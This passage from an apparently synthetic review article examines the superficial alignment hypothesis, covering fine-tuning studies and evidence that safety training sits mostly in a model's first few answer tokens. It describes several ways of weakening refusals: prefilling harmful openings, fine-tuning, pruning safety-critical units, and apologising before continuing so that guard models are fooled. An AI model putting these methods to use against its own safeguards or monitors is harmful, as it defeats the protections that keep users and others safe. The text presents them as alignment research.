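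The fine-tuned models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the fine-tuned model. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator explain the same machine learning method in nearly the same form, but the imitator's explanation is completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4 showed the same pattern when used as a judge.

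This weakens LIMA's main result. If voters reward style, LIMA's 43% shows that 1,000 examples can teach style well, which is one half of the hypothesis. It doesn't show that GPT-4's far more extensive post-training added little besides style, because voters might not have noticed other improvements.

But the same experiments support the other half. Fine-tuning on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers added almost no knowledge, while using a larger base model steadily improved the scores, and Gudibande and colleagues conclude that capability comes mainly from pretraining. The imitation models also produced less toxic text, which the researchers attribute to the models learning to decline as ChatGPT does. Declining can apparently be learned from examples of a model's answers, though the toxicity scores themselves came from an automatic classifier.

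*LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned two other base models on LIMA's data and ran the benchmark tests that critics said LIMA lacked. With GPT-4 as the judge, models fine-tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples beat models fine-tuned on two datasets of more than 56,000 examples each. On standard benchmarks such as MMLU, the models fine-tuned on the larger datasets did better.

The larger datasets consisted mostly of short, trivia-like questions and answers, much like the benchmarks. Jha and colleagues suspected that this resemblance mattered more than the number of examples. Training on a random 1,000 to 5,000 examples from the larger datasets gave about the same benchmark scores as training on the full sets, but the resulting models did badly when GPT-4 judged their answers. Combining 1,000 of these examples with LIMA's 1,000 gave good results on both kinds of test.

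The benchmark gap was therefore largely due to format, and a small number of examples closed it. This supports the corollary for fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs but does not test it for reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also accept that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training beyond what a prompt can provide.

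## Three measures of how much post-training adds

LIMA and URIAL showed that 1,000 examples or a good prompt can turn a base model into a fairly good assistant. It remained unclear how much of post-training is superficial, partly because "superficial" had no measurable definition. Three later studies each defined it differently, by whether a few examples provide all the benefit of post-training, whether a change to the model's last layer reproduces that benefit, or how many bits it takes to describe the benefit. The same model can be superficially aligned by one measure and not by another.

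### Whether performance levels off

If alignment only teaches a format, more examples should stop helping once the model has learned it. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They fine-tuned each model on increasingly large sets of examples, from 100 to several thousand. The tasks were programming, following precise instructions, solving grade-school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset, and answering questions that require combining two facts.

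The scores fitted a power law,

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on arithmetic, $a$ was 19.47 and $b$ was 7.66. This curve gives about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after the full 7,500, so performance had not levelled off. (It must do so eventually, since the formula passes 100% at about 280,000 examples.) In programming, the same model came much closer to levelling off. Its fitted score rises only from 33% at 100 examples to 40% at 10,000.

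To find out what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors dropped sharply within the first 100 examples and then changed little, as the SAH predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

The content of the examples mattered as well as their number. Llama 3 8B scored 14.7% on the arithmetic test after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 arithmetic problems. Yet GPT-4o, comparing the two models' answers to the same problems, preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time and the arithmetic-trained model's 0.24% of the time. This is further evidence that preference votes can favor style over correctness.

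Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether post-training helps a model use new knowledge. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. Some questions took two steps, such as naming the father of a particular year's most-streamed singer. With the relevant news item in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of the two-step questions correctly. A version post-trained on two-step questions about older facts answered 71% correctly.

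Part of that gain probably came from learning a general assistant format. The base model answered only 49% of the direct questions, even though the news item in its prompt contained the answer. Fine-tuning it on LIMA's general examples raised its score on the two-step questions to 48%, without any practice on such questions. The remaining 23 points are harder to explain this way.

The researchers conclude that the SAH is "at best, an over-simplification". That seems fair if the SAH means that a few examples are always enough. But they tested a stronger hypothesis than LIMA's. Their version says that a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining and that a small number of examples saturates its performance on any task, while LIMA says "almost entirely" and doesn't mention saturation. Performance that rises with more examples also can't show where an ability came from. A base model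 might already solve a problem occasionally, and more examples might make it do so more often.

### Retraining only the output layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues define "superficial" by where in the network a change occurs. Most of a language model's layers turn the text so far, $x_t$, into a list of activations, $f(x_t)$. A final output layer multiplies these by a table of weights, $W$, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. They call an aligned model's behavior superficial if a base model can reproduce it with only a new output layer, because changing that layer affects which words come out but not how the model relates the parts of the text to each other.

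They froze the base model's other layers and trained a correction, $\Delta W$, to its output weights. The aim was to match the next-token probabilities of the aligned model:

$$P^{b}_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big((W_b+\Delta W)\,f_b(x_t)\big)$$

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t \sum_v P^{a}_t(v)\,\log\frac{P^{a}_t(v)}{P^{b}_t(v)}$$

Here $b$ is the base model, $a$ is the aligned model, $v$ runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. Because the correction imitates the aligned model's probabilities, it can learn new material only from them.

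The table shows the results for Llama 2. A GPT judge graded answers to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench on a five-grade scale, and the harm rate is the share of answers that got the worst grade.

| Model | Arithmetic accuracy (%) | AdvBench harm rate (%) | ToxiGen toxicity score | True and informative answers on TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7 | 66 | 0.77 | 34 |
| 7B base, new output layer | 14.0 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
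| 7B aligned | 23.0 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| 13B base | 6.6 | 80 | 0.85 | 23 |
| 13B base, new output layer | 22.6 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| 13B aligned | 32.4 | 0 | 0 | 71 |

The new output layer removed all the measured harm but recovered only 53% of the smaller model's arithmetic gain and 62% of the larger one's. With a Mistral model, it reduced the harm rate from 92% to 12%, compared with 6% for the aligned version, and recovered only a quarter of the arithmetic gain.

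One arithmetic problem, which asks for the total cost of three kinds of pastry bought by the dozen, shows what the layer could and couldn't do. The base model just added the three prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it worked through the problem step by step, as the aligned model does, and this made better use of its arithmetic. It calculated the three costs correctly as \$204, \$160 and \$330, but gave the total as \$894 instead of \$694, which the aligned model got right.

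The safety part also moved easily between models. Chen, Perin and colleagues built a variant that adjusts a model's token scores directly, so it fits models of different sizes. The variant learned from the 7B model also reduced the 13B model's harm rate to zero. In another test, fine-tuning had raised the aligned 7B model's harm rate to 96%, and attaching the variant lowered it to 8%.

Teaching the 7B base model to be helpful did not also teach it to refuse. Its harm rate rose from 66% to 84% after fine-tuning on LIMA's examples, presumably because it had become better at doing what users ask.

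An output layer works much like a collection of linear probes, one for each token. It can make "sorry" likely after a harmful request only if the base model's activations already distinguish such requests from others. The result therefore suggests that pretraining supplied that signal, but it does not show that safety training is entirely superficial. As with probes, the signal need not be harmfulness itself.

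The arithmetic result is ambiguous too. The part the new layer failed to recover depends on changes deeper in the network, but those changes might only have helped the model apply what it learned in pretraining.

### The shortest program that reaches a target score

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues ask instead how much information it takes to adapt a model. They define a task $T$ by a distribution $p$ of inputs and a rule $S$ that scores answers. In arithmetic, $S$ gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. The score of a program $P$ is its average over the inputs:

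$$\mathrm{score}_T(P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[S(x,P(x))\big]$$

The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. The conditional complexity is defined in the same way, except that the program can also use a model's weights, $\theta$, which don't count towards its length:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

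$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Without a language model, a program that solved 90% of arithmetic word problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to interpret English, plan the steps and do the sums. The SAH then becomes the claim that a short program is enough for many such complex tasks if it can use a pretrained model.

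Without adaptation, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph) raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%.

Most of those bits are ordinary Python code. The best programs of about this size mostly worked by putting a prompt before each question, and the script that does this takes 3,704 bits. If this program was one of them, the prompt took only 654 bits, or about 82 bytes. Worked examples can fit in so few bits because the researchers used the model to compress the prompt. A token to which the model assigns probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits, so one with a probability of 50% takes one bit and one with a probability of 97% takes about 0.04. The model can largely predict what a worked arithmetic problem looks like, so the examples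 take up very little space.

The count leaves out the model's weights, standard Python libraries and the effort of finding the program. Leaving out the weights is intentional, because the measure covers only what must be added to what the model already contains.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared versions of the same models from different stages of training. No program they tried got Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on arithmetic with random weights, but the best program reached 67.6% with the pretrained weights. In this sense, pretraining makes the performance reachable, though the program that reached it was about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) long. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best arithmetic score required about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model.

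After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved performance further. The post-trained weights already contain most of the adaptation, so a short program is enough to reach good performance.

Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best arithmetic score from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it seems to have done more than make already attainable scores easier to reach. Some of the gain may have another source, because the post-training data included questions based on GSM8K's training set. The pretrained version also seems to date from the end of the first training stage, before SmolLM3 trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens in a middle stage.

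### How program length changes the other two results

Measuring program length puts earlier evidence for the SAH on one scale. Prompts like URIAL's are the shortest programs and bring modest gains. Programs that contain a small training set, as in LIMA, do better at medium lengths. The longest programs store new weights.

On this view, the rising curves that Raghavendra and colleagues found do not refute the hypothesis. A task can need little information for a score of 70% and much more for 95%, so any statement of the hypothesis has to include a target score. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs barely improved the score.

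Vergara-Browne and colleagues criticise the output-layer method on two grounds. First, replacing that layer requires a long program, since the layer has about 131 million weights in Llama 2 7B, and in their tests on Olmo3 7B the method's accuracy was poor for the program's length. Second, they see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a single linear layer can read it out. A short prompt can change how every layer of a model processes a question, yet few people would call it a deep modification.

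Nobody can compute the true minimum program length, so every estimate is an upper bound. Finding a short program shows that adapting the model takes little information, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. The hypothesis is therefore much easier to support than to refute. There is also no natural cut-off below which a program counts as superficial, and the researchers decline to choose one.

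A short program can also contain more than style. A few hundred bytes could hold a password or the key step of a dangerous recipe, and a model that learned either would gain a real capability. The measure therefore differs from LIMA's original claim, which was about what kind of thing alignment teaches (a format), not how much.

The main experiments tested arithmetic, translation and following instructions, so the study provides no direct evidence about refusals. Extending it to safety would require a rule $S$ that scores whether an answer is harmful. A program can check an arithmetic answer against the correct number, but $S$ would have to be a human or a safety classifier. If it were a classifier, a short program might reach a high score by exploiting any surface cues the classifier uses.

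### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

When Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023, post-training mostly meant imitating good answers and learning people's preferences. Much of the progress in reasoning since then has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This method doesn't need worked solutions for the model to copy, so it could in principle produce something new.

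Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether it does by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $q$ each time, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost always fail on a single try, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts.

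The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this well, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 GSM8K problems it rarely solved, they found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. They conclude that the reinforcement learning of the time made models better at finding solutions already within the base model's range, and narrowed that range somewhat. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended the range.

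There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Many training methods reward correct answers but penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show that the ideal result of such training is

$$q^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, $R$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The reward then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. A solution that the base model would find once in 10,000 attempts becomes the outcome 69% of the time, while one with a probability of 1 in $10^{30}$ remains practically impossible.

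Li and Liu call the first kind of change "elicitation" and use "creation" only for training that brings previously unreachable behaviour within practical reach. They argue that both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can elicit or create behaviour, depending on what information and exploration the training adds.

### Evidence that the base model already had the ability

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study how training on mathematics changed a small Qwen model. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. Training had mainly strengthened features connected with formatting, such as breaks between steps. Artificially strengthening these features in the original model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%.

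The grading was strict and required a particular wrapper around the answer. Under lenient grading, which ignored the wrapper, accuracy changed much less. The experiment mostly shows that a short run of training taught the model how to present its answers, so it supports the SAH less strongly than it first appears to.

The same team took 29 problems that another Qwen model got right only after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model could solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But it already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were not far beyond its ability.

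The change can also be tiny. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, adjusted 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers reached 83%. Some of this gain may again come from format, because the researchers also quote a score of 88.2% for the untrained model under a different test setup.

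The results on harder problems are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%. However, the starting model had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't measure the full change from a base model.

Morris and colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. They trained on 7,500 GSM8K problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, so the reward supplied at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large gains in mathematics from training on a single problem, which can hardly contain much mathematical knowledge.

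But training can change a model a lot even when little information goes in. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself receives only the rules and the results, yet it can discover strategies nobody gave it. It finds them through computation, which program length doesn't measure. A short script could run reinforcement learning for months, so even large gains from that training could count as superficial by this measure.

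Pretraining also affects how well this kind of training works. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares Qwen models, whose pretraining was strong in mathematics and science, with Llama models. In those subjects, the Qwen models learned general skills even from scarce data or unreliable rewards. The Llama models soon stopped improving and tended to memorise answers.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds something new

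The opposing evidence starts from a weakness in the usual training method. In a common version, the model attempts a problem several times, and attempt $i$ influences training in proportion to

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and spread of the rewards for that problem, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero and the reward teaches the model nothing. The problems just beyond a model's range are therefore the ones it can't learn from.

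Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while their method raised it by 9.8. The models could solve a wider range of problems after this training, but reinforcement learning alone did not produce the gain, because the teacher's solutions added outside information. Sixty solutions were too few to cover the test problems, though they could teach general methods.

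*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model doesn't need a teacher if it can practise the smaller steps of a problem. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in ten million attempts, or practically never. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, it solves the problem 35% of the time. The base model could sometimes do each step, but almost never all ten together. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, but "learning a format" describes it poorly.

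The length of training also seems to matter. When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy under lenient grading rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the later gain did not come only from better presentation. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which prolonged reinforcement learning, with periodic resets, led models to strategies absent from the base model.

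Some results suggest that the two stages of post-training do different things. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a small amount of supervised fine-tuning was enough to teach a 1-billion-parameter model the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. If so, the SAH describes supervised fine-tuning fairly well but not reinforcement learning.

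Even where reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, the change matters to users, who usually see one answer rather than the best of 256. It matters at least as much for safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request only some of the time will comply if the user keeps trying.

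## Safety training concentrated in the first words of an answer

When an aligned model refuses a request, it usually does so in its first few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training changes a model's predictions mostly over those first few words. They call this shallow safety alignment. As a result, an answer that doesn't open with a refusal may well turn out harmful.

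### Where aligned and base models differ

Lin and colleagues had compared aligned and base models on ordinary answers written by the aligned model, and found that the two models differed less and less as an answer went on. Qi and colleagues wanted to know how an aligned model treats text it would normally never write, so they generated harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, using a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused such requests.

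At every position $k$ in these answers, they gave the aligned model and its base model the request $x$ and the answer so far, $y_{<k}$, and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions for the next token, the same quantity that Chen, Perin and colleagues minimised when they trained a new output layer:

$$D_k=\sum_v \pi_a(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_a(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_b(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

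Here $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ are the probabilities that the aligned and base models give to token $v$. The divergence is large when the aligned model gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. Suppose the aligned model gives a 95% probability to a first word that starts a refusal, the base model gives it 5%, and all other words are grouped as one alternative. The divergence is then about 2.65, using natural logarithms.

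For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Since the text was harmful throughout, the low later values mean that the aligned model would continue a harmful answer much as the base model would. A high value is harder to interpret because, as Qi and colleagues point out, two models can differ a lot without either being safer.

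A second experiment tested the effect of a refusal's opening words alone. Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers made base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with similar phrases, and GPT-4 judged the results.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama 2 7B: harmful answers (%) | Gemma 7B: harmful answers (%) |
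|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With the longest opening, the base models were about as safe as the aligned ones, which gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time without an opening. Base models have evidently learned from pretraining text that people who decline a request don't usually go on to fulfil it. Judges from the GPT-4 family have shown a strong preference for apologies, which may explain some of the drop in harmful answers, but hardly all of it.

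This result fits the SAH, but the researchers supplied the opening every time, so safety training must still teach a model when to refuse.

Qi and colleagues also showed that protecting the first few tokens helps preserve safety during fine-tuning, which often makes an aligned model less safe even when the data is harmless. After ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations, Llama 2's share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When the researchers strongly limited how much training could change the first five tokens and only weakly limited changes to later ones, the share rose to 3.2%, and the model summarised almost as well. Gemma hardly became less safe with either method, so this evidence comes from one model.

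### Why training changes so little after the opening

Qi and colleagues offer an explanation for why each stage of post-training concentrates safety training in the first words of an answer. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example answers, and nobody would naturally start to explain how to commit a burglary and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it generates itself. Once it opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, training rarely penalises what would follow a harmful opening.

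The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor, the probability of the harmful first token $h_1$. The second factor, the probability of the rest of the answer given $h_1$, can stay as high as it was in the base model.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) attributes the pattern to how training signals spread through a text. An early token is part of the context for every later prediction, so errors at many later positions also correct how the model processes it. Because a late token affects few predictions besides its own, the paper argues, the signal weakens along the answer. On harmful requests, the divergence between Llama 3.1 8B and its base model fell from about 1.8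 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

This mechanism would apply to training on any kind of text, so it fits Lin and colleagues' finding about ordinary answers but explains little about safety in particular.

Bach and colleagues also looked for tokens that the base model considered more probable than the aligned model did, and treated them as signs of incomplete safety training. They found more of them in harmful contexts than in harmless ones (45 against 30 early in an answer, and 35 against 25 later). Most were punctuation and formatting. I doubt that these tokens show incomplete safety training. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so any two models that differ must have some such tokens. The tokens were also most common at the start of answers, where safety training had the strongest effect. And the comparison was between base Llama 3.1 and aligned Llama 3,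 so some of the differences may have nothing to do with safety training.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give an explanation more specific to refusals. If a base model can predict the rest of a refusal from its first few words, training on the rest teaches it very little. This is because fine-tuning corrects the score of the right token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Lyu and colleagues prove that the training signal nearly disappears when $p$ is close to 1. But in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, $p$ rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5, where the correction is still about half its maximum. This can explain why the signal is weaker at later positions, but not why it would be missing.

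Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a stronger conclusion for training that minimises expected harm while penalising distance from the base model. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer once its first $t$ tokens are known. Then

$$I_t=\mathbb{E}\big[(h_t-h_{t-1})^2\big]$$

measures how much token $t$ changes that expectation. Young proves that the training signal at position $t$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$. If the first five tokens settle whether an answer will be harmful, no signal reaches the sixth, however long or carefully a developer trains the model. On this account, shallow alignment is the best solution to the problem that developers set, and better optimisation won't remove it.

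The proof assumes that the early tokens determine whether an answer is harmful. An answer that opens with a refusal and then gives the dangerous instructions would produce a training signal at later tokens. But a model can learn from such answers during training only if it writes them first, so Qi and colleagues' point about reinforcement learning applies here too.

### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

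In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) adapt the SAH to safety. They start with a model that can already fulfil malicious requests. They propose that safety training teaches it to choose between fulfilling and refusing them, which is an implicit binary classification, and gives it a simple refusal mechanism with a few stock replies.

This hypothesis is narrower than the SAH and avoids one of its problems. A model that fails at mathematics may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but present it badly. A model that can carry out a harmful request has the knowledge it needs, so researchers can study the effect of safety training separately from what the model knows.

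Li and Kim first compared a model's activations for a harmful request alone, the request plus the start of a refusal, and the request plus the start of a compliant answer. The activations for the request alone were closer to those for the refusal in aligned models, and closer to those for the compliant answer in models without safety training. Li and Kim call this evidence "necessary but not enough", which seems right, because any model that reliably refuses would probably show the same pattern, whatever its reasons for refusing.

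They then reasoned that a simple binary choice should need only a small part of the network. To test this, they sorted a model's computing units by how much removing them affected safety and general ability.

| Model | Units removed | Harmful answers, before → after (%) | General test accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Safety-critical (1.3% of units) | 18 → 84 | 58.3 → 56.9 |
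| Llama 2 7B Chat | Redundant (14.8%) | 18 → 19 | 58.3 → 55.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Safety-critical (1.4%) | 29 → 93 | 61.2 → 57.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Redundant (6.6%) | 29 → 24 | 61.2 → 60.8 |

These figures are for models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. With a system prompt, removing the safety-critical units raised Llama 2's share of harmful answers only from 3% to 19%, so much of its ability to refuse survived. Llama 3's share still rose from 2% to 80%.

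### Whether a few units make safety superficial

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) also found that safety depends on a small part of the network. It copied the activations of about 20,000 neurons from a model with preference training for safety into a version without it, which recovered over 90% of the trained model's safety performance. These neurons made up 5.7% of those in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. The two studies' percentages can't be compared directly because the studies used different methods and counted different units.

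Any decision to refuse must eventually change which words the model produces, and only a few units may make this last connection, even if the decision depends on a sophisticated concept of harm. Removing those units would stop the refusals either way, so their effect doesn't show that the model's judgement is superficial.

The best evidence for such a division comes from *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026). It compared 18 base models of up to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with their post-trained versions. Linear probes could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well before post-training as after. But in all 18 pairs, post-training strengthened the tendency of the networks' neurons to push the next word towards a refusal when the prompt was harmful. The median share of this push that came from the last quarter of the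 network rose from 23% to 64%.

Post-training thus seems to link a distinction the base model already makes to the words of a refusal. This supports Li and Kim's account of what safety training adds, but it doesn't show whether the distinction is based on harmfulness itself or on a set of surface cues.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) argues that refusals rest on shallow rules because they don't depend on a model's reasoning. When the researchers switched off the attention heads most important for reasoning, a probe's accuracy on a reasoning task fell to about 50%, or chance, while the safety results stayed largely intact. But the experiment measured what a probe could read from the activations, not whether the model still refused. Also, even someone who understands harm well may need little reasoning to recognise an openly harmful request.

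Researchers disagree about whether the critical units are the only ones that can keep a model safe. Li and Kim report that freezing them during later fine-tuning preserves a model's safety. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) found that freezing a different set of safety-critical neurons was not enough to protect Llama 2, even when the fine-tuning data were harmless. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen neurons.

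The concentration may also result from the usual training methods. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) describes a training method that spreads safety over more attention heads, and reports that it makes models more robust without reducing their general abilities. If that result holds up, Li and Kim's percentages describe how current models refuse, but refusal doesn't have to depend on so few units.

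### Training models to recover partway through an answer

If models never see an answer change course, an obvious remedy is to train them on answers that do. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came straight after the request. The rest of the time, it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, which often broke off mid-sentence. The researchers also trained the model to keep its original answers to harmless instructions.

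When given the start of a harmful answer, the original model continued with harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases, depending on how long that start was. After the training, it did so in 3% to 5%. The rate of harmful answers under other kinds of attack fell less evenly, from 65.6% to 19.0% on one test and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. General abilities barely changed, but the model remained vulnerable to further fine-tuning on harmful data.

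The protection weakens in longer answers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models 500 tokens into a harmful answer. An ordinary Gemma 2 model refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases, and a version trained to recover refused in 47% to 61%, depending on the set of requests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this training only moves the point of failure further into the answer. Still, if the Gemma version was trained on openings about as long as Qi and colleagues', it refused about half the time at five times the greatest depth it had practised.

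Young's analysis suggests a more general remedy, a penalty at every position for failing to turn back towards safety. If the base model would start a refusal at some point with probability $p_0$, the ideal result of training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ is

$$P=\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\beta\right)$$

With $p_0$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 5, the probability of turning back rises to 60%. However, Young defines turning back by words such as "Sorry". A model could therefore avoid the penalty by apologising and then carrying on, and answers of this kind mislead some guard models.

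Bach and colleagues instead trained models on harmful answers while suppressing the tokens that the base model favored. They report these rates of harmful output when an answer had already begun harmfully:

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1 | 16.4 |

Before this training, the three newer models did much worse than Llama 2, so the problem also affects models other than those in which Qi and colleagues found it. The training changed scores on general tests by about a point at most.

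Qwen3 also discussed safety in 60% of its answers after the training, up from 38%. Bach and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper alignment makes models deliberate. Their counts give little reason to think that deliberation caused the improvement, since after training 85% of the answers that discussed safety were safe (196 of 231), compared with 82% of those that didn't (125 of 153).

### Building a safety check into the model

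With recovery training, the model must still learn implicitly to judge when an answer has become harmful. *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (ICML 2025) argues that models learn this judgement poorly because other training goals dilute it. The paper proposes explicitly training the model to classify text as safe or harmful, and using the result to influence its attention and choice of words. The model can then reassess the request and its own answer as it writes. The paper reports significantly better resistance to a range of attacks, with less than 20% extra computation.

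Zhang and colleagues found that chat models often already contain a signal that can be used to detect harm partway through an answer. These models receive a special marker where their turn begins, and safety training has taught them to refuse or comply at that marker. When the researchers inserted it again in the middle of a harmful answer, many models stopped and refused. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose from under 25% to over 95%. A linear probe on the activations at the inserted marker worked even better, catching nearly all harmful answers up to 2,500 tokens in, with few false alarms on ordinary tasks.

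These models evidently represented something related to harm while writing text they would normally refuse to write. But the test was fairly easy for a probe, because hundreds of tokens of openly harmful instructions also contain plenty of surface cues. Like any other safety classifier, a built-in check learns from labelled examples, so it can come to rely on the same cues.

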